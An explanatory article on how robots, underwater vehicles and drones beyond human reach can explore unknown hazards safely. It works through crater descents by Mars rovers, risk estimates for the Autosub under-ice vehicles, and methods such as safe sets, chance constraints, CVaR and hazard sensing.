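# Safe exploration by robots and drones where the hazards are unknown

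## Why a robot far from help cannot learn by trial and error

Safe exploration means finding the hazards in an unknown place without being harmed by them. In this field, a hazard is any place or condition that can damage or trap the robot or cause it to be lost. Safe exploration matters most for robots that nobody can reach, such as rovers on other planets, untethered underwater vehicles beneath ice, and drones in caves and damaged buildings. A robot often learns about new ground by moving onto it, and it may not be able to get back off.

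NASA faced such a choice in June 2004. Its rover Opportunity stood at the rim of Endurance, a Martian crater 130 metres across, whose inner slope exposed older rock than the mission had examined. The nearest target was only 5 to 7 metres inside the rim, down a slope of about 25 degrees. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the rover, built a test surface that copied the crater's rock and sand, tilted it to 25 degrees and drove a test rover up it. According to JPL's *Mars Rovers Continue Unique Exploration of Mars* (2004), the result held for wheels on rock but not on loose sand. Edward Weiler, NASA's associate administrator for space science, said there was "no guarantee of getting out again", so the managers also weighed the science they would lose elsewhere if the rover could not get out.

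The team sent Opportunity into Endurance Crater in stages. Observations from the rim indicated that the planned route sloped less than 20 degrees, JPL reported four days later in a second release with the same title. The team then drove all six of the rover's wheels into the crater and straight back out, to check traction from the tracks. The test worked, and the rover drove farther in the next day, according to JPL's *Entering Endurance* (2004). In November it turned back at ground that looked too treacherous, as *Opportunity Rover to Pack Up and Leave Crater* recounts. Three years later the team did the same in-and-out test at Victoria, a much larger crater. JPL's *Rover Status Report* (2007) quotes the project manager as saying that the test confirmed a safe way out. Opportunity left that crater too, as The Planetary Society's *Entering Victoria Crater* records.

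No one ever let the rover find out by experiment whether a steep sand slope would trap it, though a standard learning algorithm would have done roughly that.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning takes for granted

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards the actions that earned more. To find good actions, it must sometimes try unfamiliar ones. One common rule, epsilon-greedy, occasionally picks an action at random. Another, R-max, assumes that any action the agent has not tried enough will earn the highest possible reward. Dario Amodei and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that neither rule accounts for danger. A rover using R-max on a crater rim would therefore treat untested sand as the most rewarding place to drive.

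*Trial without Error* (2017) notes that researchers who train agents to play Atari games by trial and error do not care if the agents die millions of times before mastering a game. But a rover cannot start again after a fatal mistake. If each exploratory move had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trapping it for good, the rover would have about a 37% chance of still being free after 1,000 moves and less than a 1% chance after 5,000.

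The mathematical guarantees behind these methods have the same gap. Most of them assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can reach every state from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put it informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice, since most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They instead allow only behaviour from which the robot can still get home with a chosen probability.

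More than a decade later, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, found that nearly all of learning theory still assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that errors are recoverable. In some proofs, the agent is periodically returned to its starting point. In others, its performance is compared only with what it could still have achieved after its own errors. A rover permanently stuck in sand would score perfectly on such a measure, because nothing it could do from there would be better.

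Amodei and colleagues recommend that robots explore in simulation as much as possible, but they expect that some exploration will always have to happen in the real world. The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition with a simulated track and a physical one, shows why. In *UAVs Beneath the Surface*, Petrlík, Petráček and colleagues (2022) describe entering drones in both. The simulated motion sensor suffered no propeller vibration, so the team could use a position-tracking method that stayed accurate even in places with few distinctive shapes. The real drones had to use a different method. In the 2021 final, one of them lost track of its position in a featureless corridor, and errors in its map blocked every place it might have flown to next, so it hovered until its battery ran out.

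### Three places where nobody can help

Conditions differ a good deal between vehicles, so a method that suits one may be useless for another. The table compares NASA's current rover Perseverance, the autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) Ran, and the competition drones. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) covers the rover. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes Ran, which is seven metres long and worked under Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes an earlier version of the drones. The Mars signal times are calculated from the distances that JPL and NASA publish.

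| | Mars rover | AUV under ice | Drone in a cave or building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication delay | About 12.5 minutes one way at the average distance JPL gives, about 22 at the greatest distance NASA gives; JPL routinely sends commands once each Martian morning | No continuous contact during a dive, so University of Gothenburg programs the route in advance | Near-instant while the radio link holds, but Petrlík and colleagues report that walls often cut it |
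| Sensing range | Orbital images cover the route; human planners usually set waypoints no more than 100 m apart | The university gives no sonar range; the terrain under the ice is often completely unknown | 25 m for the laser scanner on the early drones, which flew at up to 1 m/s in narrow tunnels |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, on firm ground | No: the battery drains while 200–500 m of ice blocks the surface | Only briefly: 25 minutes of flight, and hovering uses it up |
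| Is rescue possible? | No | Rarely: searchers with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones failed to find Ran | Not in the competition, which barred people from the course; in a real collapse, entry may endanger the rescuers |

The row on stopping matters more than the row on delay. A Mars rover has the longest signal delay of the three, but it can stand still while people decide what to do. Opportunity reached the rim of Victoria crater nine months before NASA announced the planned descent, and spent part of that time driving about a quarter of the way around it to examine rock layers and possible entry routes, according to JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Ready for Descent Into Crater*. Waiting did carry some risk, because the rover was ageing and a failed wheel inside the crater might have made it impossible to climb out, but waiting overnight for an answer seldom decides whether a rover survives.

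An AUV under ice cannot pause safely. If it stops, it loses charge while still under the ice, and it cannot escape by surfacing as an underwater vehicle could in open sea. The Gothenburg team therefore began cautiously, with dives near the seabed and outside the ice, and worked up to measurements close to the ice.

Drones have the least time of all. A multi-rotor needs constant corrections even to hover, and hovering uses energy that it may need for the way back. Larger drones are limited too. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes a 5.6-kilogram cave drone, designed for long flights and safe returns, that can fly for at most 20 minutes. In an unfinished nuclear power plant, a drone described in *The MRS UAV System* (2020) covered up to 100 metres in 200 seconds. At that pace, a drone with 25 minutes of battery could go about 375 metres before turning round, if it kept no battery in reserve.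 Radio relays can extend communication a little. In the simulated caves of *Large-Scale Exploration of Cave Environments by Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023), three drones ended their missions as relays in a chain, with neighbours at most 50 metres apart.

### The vocabulary, with the crater as the example

A *state* is the robot's situation at one moment. At its simplest, this is the map cell the robot occupies, but it can also include details such as battery charge or a broken wheel. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model made of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. If Opportunity were on rock, the command "drive one metre downhill" would almost surely move it to the next cell down. On sand, the same command might leave it where it was or somewhat to the side.

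The *seed set* contains the states that the operators know to be safe before exploration starts, such as the firm ground on the rim where the rover has already driven. The *safe set* contains every state that the robot's data show, with a stated confidence, to be within the safety limits. It starts as the seed set and grows as the robot takes measurements. A state outside the safe set may also be safe, but the data do not yet show this with enough confidence.

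To grow the safe set, the robot has to predict what untouched ground is like, usually with a *Gaussian process* (GP), a statistical model that uses measurements from some places to predict the same quantity at others and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty grows with distance from the measurements. It determines a *confidence interval*, the range in which the true value should lie with a stated probability. Suppose the slope limit is 25 degrees. Half a metre below the rim, the model predicts 15 degrees, with a 95% interval from 13 to 17. Five metres down, it predicts 18 degrees, with an interval from 8 to 28. Both predictions are under the limit, but only the nearer cell belongs in the safe set, because the interval for the farther one extends past 25.

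Such an interval can be wide for two reasons. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, and the rover can reduce it by taking more measurements, preferably from a place already in the safe set. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the world or in the sensor. If the wheels slip by a different amount on every pass over the same sand, a hundred passes will show the engineers how much the slip varies but will not remove the variation, so the only protection is a safety margin. A robot that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty will either keep measuring randomness it cannot reduce or avoid ground that one more measurement could have shown to be safe.

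### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Plaut and colleagues use a small example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show that caution is not enough for a robot that starts with no knowledge. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The agent cannot ignore an untried action, because it may be the good one, but trying it risks low reward forever. Better reasoning does not help, because the agent can learn which action is good only by taking one.

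Methods for avoiding catastrophic errors can be grouped by what they assume: that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. A rover in a crater can make errors it cannot recover from. Outside help suits a robot that has time to wait for it, as Perseverance does on most days but a drone with eight minutes of battery left hardly ever does. Robots far from help must therefore rely mostly on prior knowledge. This approach can have demanding requirements, including resets, which nobody can perform on a rover. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that the closest earlier results without outside help needed a behaviour known in advance to be safe by some margin, observable safety costs, and periodic resets.

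To explore terrain safely, a robot needs at least a safe starting point and some regularity in the ground. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls the task "hopeless" unless the agent begins in a safe location, because a robot that starts in a trap gets its data too late to avoid it. The paper also calls the task "impossible" without any prior knowledge of how the safety-relevant quantity behaves. If the slope at one point gives no information about the slope one metre on, the robot can learn about the next cell only by entering it. But if the engineers know that the slope changes by at most 4 degrees per metre, a measurement of 15 degrees rules out anything above 25 degrees for the next two and a half metres.

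Cameras and laser scanners help a great deal because they measure ground the robot has not entered. But an image is useful only if the robot or its operators already know how the ground's appearance relates to danger. JPL's test on the tilted surface provided that knowledge for rock but not for loose sand, and the team planned the route accordingly.

Any promise of safety is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Another of the competition drones hit a metal rod that stuck out of a tunnel wall. Its scanner had detected some thin objects like this, but Petrlík and colleagues explain that the mapping software often marked their cells as "free" again when other laser beams passed through those cells and hit the wall behind. A thin rod is also about the worst case for a regularity assumption, because the robot can't infer anything about the rod from clear air ten centimetres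 away.

### Where the ideas came from

Early researchers assumed that designers could list the bad outcomes. According to Turchetta and colleagues, Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability of reaching undesirable states known in advance. Hans and colleagues in 2008 and Geramifard and colleagues in 2011 judged safety from the robot's best estimate of how the world behaves, and Moldovan and Abbeel criticised both for ignoring how uncertain that estimate was. Control engineers such as Gillula and Tomlin used reachability analysis, which computes where a system could end up under bounded disturbances. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety around the robot's ability to return home, and tried this approach on Martian terrain. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues brought this existing robotics question to a wider audience by including safe exploration in their list of concrete problems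 in AI safety, though they called it arguably the most studied problem on the list. The same year, Turchetta and colleagues published SafeMDP, an algorithm that expands a region known to be safe one certified step at a time. In *Trial without Error*, a human blocks catastrophic actions. Plaut and colleagues have since proved that an agent with a mentor can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, provided that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

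### The order of the work

To build such a robot, people must first decide which limits it must respect and what chance of losing it the owners will accept, because no algorithm can decide this for them. The engineers then need to estimate the hazards using maps, cameras, sonar and the wheels' contact with the ground. With these estimates, they can require a way back from every place the robot visits, expand the region it may enter, and choose where in that region it should go next. Vehicles that cannot simply stop also need a manoeuvre prepared in case the plan fails. The next questions are how far the robot may go without human approval and how it can detect trouble and recover alone. Finally, the engineers need tests that show whether the safety claims are justified.

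## Setting the safety limits and the acceptable chance of loss

The owners of a robot usually begin with a general wish not to lose it, which engineers have to turn into two kinds of number that route-planning software can use. Limits define what the robot may do at any moment, such as how steep a slope it may climb. A risk budget is the highest probability of loss the owners will accept over the whole mission. It is needed because no set of limits reduces that probability to zero.

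### Six limits

Most exploring robots need some version of the limits below. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Limit | What it guards against | How engineers arrive at a number |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Sliding, tipping over or failing to climb back out | The steepest slope the vehicle managed in tests, less a margin |
| Slip (the share of commanded wheel travel that does not become forward motion) | Wheels digging themselves in | A level at which the rover must stop; at 40% slip, 10 m of wheel travel moves it only 6 m |
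| Clearance | Collision | Half the vehicle's width, plus its position error, plus how far it strays from its path: 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 m for a small drone |
| Depth | Water pressure crushing the hull | The rated depth, less a margin |
| Energy reserve | Running flat before the robot gets home | The energy needed for the way back, plus a fixed share for surprises |
| Position error | Missing the exit, or hitting an obstacle that is on the map | The largest error with which the robot could still find its way out; an error of 0.5% of distance travelled comes to 300 m after 60 km |

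These limits depend on one another. A slipping rover uses more energy per metre, and if it measures distance by counting wheel turns, it also loses track of its position and needs more clearance. Reserves shorten missions. The drone with 25 minutes of battery that could fly 375 metres before turning round can fly only 300 if it keeps a fifth of its battery in reserve.

### What a margin has to cover

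Engineers might set a planning limit of 25 degrees for a rover rated to climb 30-degree slopes. The five-degree margin has to cover looser sand than the test sand, a stone under one wheel that tilts the body further, and errors in the map.

Whether a five-degree margin is enough depends on the accuracy of the map, because map error alone can use up most of it. Suppose the software calculates the slope from two heights one metre apart, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 centimetres. The difference between the heights then has a typical error of about 7 centimetres. If the errors follow a bell curve, ground that the map shows at 25 degrees will really be steeper than 30 degrees about 6% of the time. With height errors of 2 centimetres, this happens about once in 20,000 times.

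Engineers also need to know which uncertainty each margin covers. If the planning software already rejects any cell whose confidence interval reaches the limit, adding a margin for map error counts that error twice. The robot then avoids ground it could cross, which can put targets out of reach. The nearest rock target in Endurance Crater lay down a slope of about 25 degrees, so a limit of 20 degrees would have ruled it out.

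### Sharing out the risk

The earlier rover's one-in-a-thousand risk per move gives about a 63% chance of loss over 1,000 independent moves (1 − 0.999^1000). If the owners instead accept only a 1% chance of loss over those 1,000 moves, the risk per move can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.001%. For a chance this small, dividing 1% by 1,000 gives practically the same answer.

The 63% figure is correct only if the steps are independent, and often they aren't. If the main danger is that a whole valley has softer sand than the map suggests, the steps succeed or fail together, and the total risk could be as low as 0.1%. Dividing the budget is still safe in that case, though it may be more cautious than necessary, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The shares don't have to be equal. A team could allocate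 0.5% to one steep descent to a valuable target and 0.0005% to each of the other 999 steps.

A *chance constraint* puts such a share into a form that planning software can check. For a slope limit, it reads:

P(slope at step t > 25°) ≤ δₜ, with δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

Here δₜ is the share for one step and Δ is the budget for the mission. If the predicted slope of a cell follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the constraint becomes μ + zσ ≤ 25°, where z is 1.64 when δ is 5% and 4.26 when δ is 0.001%. In the earlier example, the near cell below the crater rim had a predicted slope of 15° and a standard deviation of about 1°, so it passes even when δ is 0.001%, with a total of 19.3°. The far cell had a predicted slope of 18° and a standard deviation of about 5°, so it fails even when δ is 5%, with a total of 26.2°.

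A robot can break a limit and survive, because the margin is there to absorb the violation. If one violation in fifty would trap the rover, a 1% chance of loss allows a 50% chance of a violation, so the owners have to say which of the two probabilities they are limiting. A multiplier of 4.26 also depends on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail. A few dozen measurements cannot confirm a probability of one in 100,000, and real ground may produce extreme slopes more often than the curve predicts.

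### When the size of the loss matters

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome but not its severity. Suppose a rover has two routes. Route A always uses 10 units of energy. Route B uses 6 with probability 0.95 and 60 with probability 0.05. Route B uses 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 60 = 8.7 units on average, so a planner that minimises average energy use will choose it. A chance constraint that allows a 5% chance of using more than 50 units also allows B, and would still allow it if the bad outcome used 6,000 units.

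*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst given share of outcomes. For the worst 10%, half of that share consists of the 60-unit outcome and the other half of 6-unit outcomes, so the CVaR of route B is (0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 6) / 0.10 = 33. Route A has a CVaR of 10 and is the better choice by this measure. The general formula, for a cost C and a worst share α, is:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over c of [ c + E(max(C − c, 0)) / α ]

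E is the average. For route B with α = 0.10, the minimum is at c = 6, which again gives 6 + (0.05 × 54) / 0.10 = 33.

The choice of α reflects how cautious the owners are. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average and B is the better option. A is better when α is two-thirds or less, so on these numbers the owners need not be very cautious to prefer it. Some planners minimise CVaR directly, which suits outcomes that vary by degree, such as energy use, time or damage. When the only bad outcome is total loss, the owners need to know little more than its probability.

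### How Autosub3's owners set their number

Both the acceptable chance of loss and the estimated chance to compare with it must come from outside these calculations. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton had to determine both after losing its AUV Autosub2. On 16 February 2005, the vehicle failed to return from beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres inside the edge of the Fimbul ice shelf (Fimbulisen) in Antarctica, as Griffiths and Trembanis recount in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*.

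Nobody could examine the wreck of Autosub2, so the board of inquiry estimated the probability of each possible cause (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). It assigned 52% to a manufacturing or assembly fault, 25% to maintenance and 14% to design. The board accepted that the engineering was sound, but it found that the design team had no formal procedure for assessing risk, which it called a "major management weakness".

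Under the centre's new procedure, the Director, as the vehicle's owner, set an acceptable probability of loss based on what the vehicle cost to buy, run and replace and on the Director's own appetite for risk. The lead scientist listed the missions and their distances, and the engineers then estimated the chance of loss. If it exceeded the Director's limit, the team had to reduce the risk or drop missions.

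The probability of loss was hard to estimate because only two AUVs had ever attempted missions under an ice shelf. One disappeared on its first and Autosub2 on its second. The replacement vehicle, Autosub3, had never been under one, but it had a detailed fault record: 63 faults over 28 missions, and none in another 10. In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis (2008) describe recruiting ten AUV specialists from outside the centre. Eight of them answered the question used for the final model. For each fault, they estimated the probability that it would have led to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They gave 1,863 probabilities in total and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

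### How far the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed a great deal. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths list each expert's average probability of loss over the 63 faults. Under an ice shelf, these averages ranged from 7% to 39%. The experts disagreed more sharply about single faults. On one mission, the vehicle's homing system failed and it headed off in an uncontrolled direction until the operators stopped it with an acoustic command. The experts' probabilities of loss for this fault under an ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%.

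Much of the disagreement came from the experts' differing assumptions. When a missing sensor sent the vehicle off course in open water, one expert gave an 80% chance of loss because he assumed the ship could no longer track it, while others assumed it could. In another case, the crew had found a loose rudder on deck and fixed it before launch, yet two experts judged the fault as if nobody had noticed it. Of the 16 recommendations Brito and colleagues made for experts to reconsider their answers, 15 concerned misunderstandings. However, they queried only answers that were higher than everyone else's, so the corrections would almost certainly make the outlook more optimistic, as they expected.

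The team compared two ways of averaging the experts' probabilities into one number per fault. A linear pool is a weighted average, with the experts' own confidence ratings as weights. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities and takes a root. If two experts say 1% and 90%, the linear pool gives about 46% and the logarithmic pool about 9%. For the homing fault, the pools gave 48% and 24%. The team chose the linear pool because one answer of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, which happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water. They also built two models for each environment, one from the more optimistic experts and one from the more pessimistic.

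### From faults to a survival curve

The engineers still had to get from single faults to whole missions. They adapted the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which medical statisticians use to estimate how many patients survive for a given time. Here, distance takes the place of time. The ordinary version counts each fault as either a certain loss or no loss. The adapted version uses the experts' probability:

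S(r) = the product, over all faults at distances rᵢ below r, of (1 − Pᵢ / nᵢ)

S(r) is the chance of surviving to distance r, and Pᵢ is the judged probability that fault i leads to loss. In the simplest case, with at most one fault per mission, nᵢ is the number of missions that got at least as far as rᵢ. A mission that ended without a fault counts in nᵢ for every rᵢ up to the distance where it stopped.

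Suppose the record contains ten missions. One had a fault at 20 kilometres that the experts judged 50% likely to be fatal. All ten missions had reached that distance, so the estimated probability of survival falls to 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. At 60 kilometres, another mission had a fault judged 80% likely to be fatal, but only four missions had got that far. The estimate is multiplied by 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8, which lowers it to 0.76. At long distances, such a curve depends on very few missions, so one judgment can change it a lot.

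Autosub3's optimistic survival curve for ice shelves dropped by about 0.10 in the first 30 kilometres and by only 0.02 over the next 70. This suggested running the vehicle first for some distance in water where the ship could recover it, as a precaution, because many of the early faults would appear there. The chance of surviving to 100 kilometres would be about 88% from the start, but about 98% (0.88 / 0.90) once the vehicle had completed 30.

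The table compares the Director's limits with the estimates for the planned campaign under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The ranges run from the optimistic model's estimate to the pessimistic model's.

| Planned missions | Director's limit | Estimated chance of loss before precautions | Supervised distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, three of them under the ice shelf, no sea ice in front | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
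| Six, with sea ice in front | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Nine, six of them under the ice shelf, no sea ice in front | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Nine, with sea ice in front | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

Every risk estimate was above the limit. The engineers redesigned an actuator that had failed on an earlier mission and removed that mission's faults from the record. They then looked for the shortest supervised distance that would bring each risk down to the Director's figure, to save ship time.

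The final risk estimates matched the Director's limits only with the optimistic model, which for ice shelves came from just two of the eight experts. The match is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

### The campaign, the collision and the second decision

Autosub3 went to Pine Island Bay in January 2009. The team found no sea ice and chose the third set of missions. After a test dive, the vehicle completed three missions, each going 30 kilometres in under the ice and back. On the fourth, 55 kilometres in, its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice. This damaged its nose and some of its sensors, but it still reached the meeting point in open water on its own. It had also detected a ridge about 300 metres high on a seabed that the planners had assumed to be fairly flat, and the lead scientist asked for two more missions to map it.

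Three of the centre's experts judged that a collision like this had a 58% chance of destroying the vehicle. The team added this judgment to the record and fitted a smooth curve, S(r) = exp[−(r/3055)^0.5716], with r in kilometres. Brito and Griffiths used the curve to estimate a risk of about 5% for each new mission and 9% for both, if the vehicle first travelled 48 kilometres under supervision. These figures match the curve if the 48 kilometres count towards a total of 100. But each plan called for about 100 kilometres under the ice. If the supervised 48 kilometres are extra, the total is 148, and the curve gives about 8% for each mission and 15% for both. The Director, who had accepted 20% for the original nine missions, might also have approved 15%.

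The Director authorised the missions. After another test dive, Autosub3 went 55 kilometres in under the ice shelf on one mission and 45 on the other, and came back from both. It had covered 510 kilometres under the shelf in all.

### Are expert guesses data?

One objection to this procedure is that it presents opinions as statistics, and Griffiths and Trembanis partly accept this. They call the chance of losing an AUV a "trans-scientific" question, meaning one that people can state in scientific terms but cannot settle by science alone. They also cite evidence that technical expertise does not make people better at giving unbiased probabilities.

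The procedure can be defended because the faults and distances were real, and the experts supplied only the link between a fault and a loss, which nobody could have observed without losing many vehicles. The experts also agreed more on priorities than on probabilities. For ice shelves, three of the optimists' five worst faults were also among the pessimists' five worst, so the engineers knew what to repair first, whatever the true chance of loss. The Director also had to decide somehow, and the earlier method was harder to check. Before the formal exercise, Griffiths had judged the faults alone while working closely with the Autosub team, so critics could not easily separate his reasoning from his interests. With the panel, anyone could see which answers most affected the result and challenge them.

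The absolute numbers are much less trustworthy. A range of 53–86% is too wide to compare with a limit of 20%, and the choice between the two models affected the result more than any of the mathematics that followed. Even the supervised distance depended on who was judging. Griffiths's own assessment had led to 25 kilometres, about half of what the panel's answers implied for the longest set of missions. The vehicle's safe return doesn't establish how high the risk was, since a vehicle with a 40% chance of loss returns 60% of the time.

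Autosub3's fault record also had a gap that better experts could not have filled. The record came from open water, so it included no collisions with an ice ceiling, the most serious event that occurred under the glacier. A survival curve built from past faults covers machine failures much better than the hazards of a new place.

Later work has tried to close this gap by including the surroundings in the model. *Predicting risk in missions under sea ice with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Griffiths and Brito, 2008) uses a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes linked by conditional probabilities, to adjust the experts' estimates for the thickness and extent of the sea ice and for the support ship's ability to break it. *A Fuzzy‐Based Risk Assessment Framework for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Under‐Ice Missions* (Loh, Brito and colleagues, 2019) deals with new vehicles, which have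 no fault record. It applies fuzzy logic to the familiar matrix of likelihood and severity, so that a risk can be partly "medium" and partly "high". This represents vague knowledge more faithfully, but it makes the result even more dependent on the experts.

*Risk Analysis and Decision Making for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, 2023) went further by letting the estimate change during the mission. One of Chen's models predicts the loss of an underwater glider from environmental conditions and technical failures, and accounts for how these vary together. Another turns current observations into a risk map of the mission area, so the vehicle can replan its route as conditions change. Chen tested the replanning in a simulation of an oil spill in Baffin Bay. A vehicle using such a map would no longer depend on a single figure agreed before launch, but it would need a fresh estimate of the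 danger in every map cell it might enter.

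## Estimating hazards from maps, cameras, sonar and touch

Robots and their operators can look for hazards from several distances. Images from orbit cover whole regions, cameras and laser scanners cover the ground just ahead, and a wheel or foot measures only the ground it touches.

Whether a sensor can find a hazard also depends on the kind of hazard. Rocks, cliffs, steep slopes and ice ridges are dangerous because of their shape, so a sensor that measures distance can often find them before the robot gets there. Loose sand under a thin crust is dangerous because of its material, and its surface can be so flat that even a perfect height map would show it as good ground.

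### Orbital maps

The sharpest camera orbiting Mars, HiRISE on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, takes images in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. Mapmakers can compare two images taken from different angles to calculate an elevation model with one height for about every metre. The model shows crater walls and long slopes well but is too coarse to show many wheel-sized objects.

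Suppose the model gives the average height of each one-metre cell. A rock 40 centimetres on each side covers 16% of a cell, so it raises the average by only about 6 centimetres. On the map, this looks like a slope of less than 4 degrees. A vertical ledge 30 centimetres high looks like a 17-degree slope, which a rover might well be able to climb even if the ledge would stop it.

Orbital maps use little of the rover's power or time, because computers on Earth analyze them. Planners can use the maps to rule out whole regions, but they need closer observations to choose the exact path. Robots in caves or under ice start without such a map.

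### Stereo cameras and lidar

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both and calculates its distance from the shift between them. The error grows with the square of the distance:

depth error ≈ distance² × matching error / (focal length × distance between the cameras)

With cameras 40 centimetres apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the depth error is about 1.6 centimetres at 5 metres but 25 centimetres at 20 metres. Cameras need little power because they emit nothing. However, matching the two images takes computing time and fails in darkness or on smooth sand with no visible detail.

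Lidar times the return of laser pulses instead. It works in the dark and loses much less accuracy with distance, but it has to power its own light, and its measurements become sparse farther away. It is also bad at detecting drop-offs. If the scanner sits half a metre above the ground and an edge lies 5 metres ahead, the lowest beam that clears the edge drops only 10 centimetres per metre. It will reach the floor of a one-metre-deep ditch only if the ditch is more than 10 metres wide.

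Mapping software often fills such gaps with a smooth surface and calculates the slope from it. Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (2026) explain in *ProTrav* why this is dangerous. Suppose the estimated height difference across one metre of unseen ground has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 centimetres. The average surface is flat, but half of the surfaces consistent with the estimate are steeper than 18 degrees.

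ProTrav therefore uses a GP to generate many complete surfaces that fit the lidar data. It calculates the slope, roughness and step height of each surface and combines them into a cost. The planner uses the average cost plus 1.645 standard deviations.

The researchers tested this in simulation on two routes past a partly hidden cliff, with ten attempts at each. Using a map based on the average surface, the robot fell eight times on one route and ten on the other. With the same planner and ProTrav's map, it fell once on each. When the researchers removed the margin for uncertainty, the robot fell all ten times on the harder route. The margin made little difference on mountain terrain, where the lidar data were dense. One fall in ten attempts is still far too many for a robot that nobody can replace.

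### Sonar under water

Water absorbs and scatters laser light, so underwater vehicles rely mainly on sonar, which times the echoes of sound pulses. Sonar can detect a rising seabed or a ridge hanging from the ice from much farther away than a camera can, but with less detail. A beam two degrees wide covers about 3.5 metres at a range of 100 metres, and a single echo does not show where in that width the obstacle lies. Smooth, sloping ice can also reflect the pulse away from the vehicle, so a missing echo does not prove the way is clear.

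Sonar is slow as well. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in sea water, so an echo from 100 metres away takes 0.13 seconds to return. A sonar that scans 90 directions one at a time takes 12 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 18 metres. A multibeam sonar receives echoes from many directions at once, but it needs more power and processing.

Some underwater hazards have no surface to return a useful echo. Meltwater near a glacier, for example, is less salty than the sea and therefore less dense, so a vehicle balanced for sea water tends to sink in it. A vehicle that displaces two cubic metres loses 4 kilograms of lift if the density falls by 2 kilograms per cubic metre.

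### Soft ground that looks firm

In one outdoor trial of ProTrav, the robot started too close to a mound of loose soil and chose to drive up it, because the slope straight ahead had a better shape than the side of the mound. A human supervisor stopped it. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on shape cannot distinguish loose soil from firm soil.

Soils that look alike can differ greatly in strength. In *Scout-Rover cooperation*, Liu, Caporale and colleagues (2026) tested imitation lunar soil in a NASA test bed. They packed the soil down in some squares, raked it in others and sifted it loosely into the rest. The surface looked fairly flat, with a standard deviation in height of 1.7 centimetres, and the packed and loose soil were hard to tell apart by eye. They then pushed a robotic leg into the soil to measure its *penetration resistance*, which is how quickly the opposing force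 grows with depth. The averages were 5.07 newtons per cubic centimetre for packed soil, 1.34 for raked soil and 0.51 for loose soil, so the packed soil was about ten times as strong as the loose soil.

A four-legged robot then took similar measurements with its own feet. It measured the loose and raked soil fairly accurately, at 0.60 and 1.21, but underestimated the packed soil at 1.80, probably because its rubber toes deformed. This error is on the safe side, since it makes firm ground seem weaker than it is.

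The team also tried the whole sequence in the dunes of White Sands, New Mexico. They chose a site from satellite images, used lidar to find corridors with slopes below 15 degrees, and sent the walking robot to measure the sand in a 10 by 15 metre patch. When an operator drove a wheeled rover straight towards two targets, it reached the first but got stuck before the second. It reached both on a path that avoided the weak sand. This comparison shows that the method can work but is too small to give a failure rate. The walking robot followed a preset route that did not account for the risk to itself, so a mission would need a scout that walks well on sand or is expendable.

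### Predicting slip from a distance

Without a scout, a rover has to predict slip, usually as a ratio from 0 (full grip) to 1 (no forward motion), before its wheels touch the ground. One approach is to identify the type of terrain, measure its slope and look up how much the rover slipped on similar ground. *Risk-aware Path Planning via Probabilistic Fusion of Traversability Prediction for Planetary Rovers* (2023) uses a separate Gaussian process for each terrain type, trained on slopes and slips recorded on earlier drives.

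Averaging predicted slip over terrain types can hide the danger. Suppose that on a 15-degree slope a rover slips 10% on rock and 60% on sand, and that the camera software gives an 80% chance of rock and a 20% chance of sand. The average predicted slip is 20%, which is below a limit of 40%. But the rover has a one-in-five chance of slipping 60%, so the planner needs both possible slip values and their probabilities.

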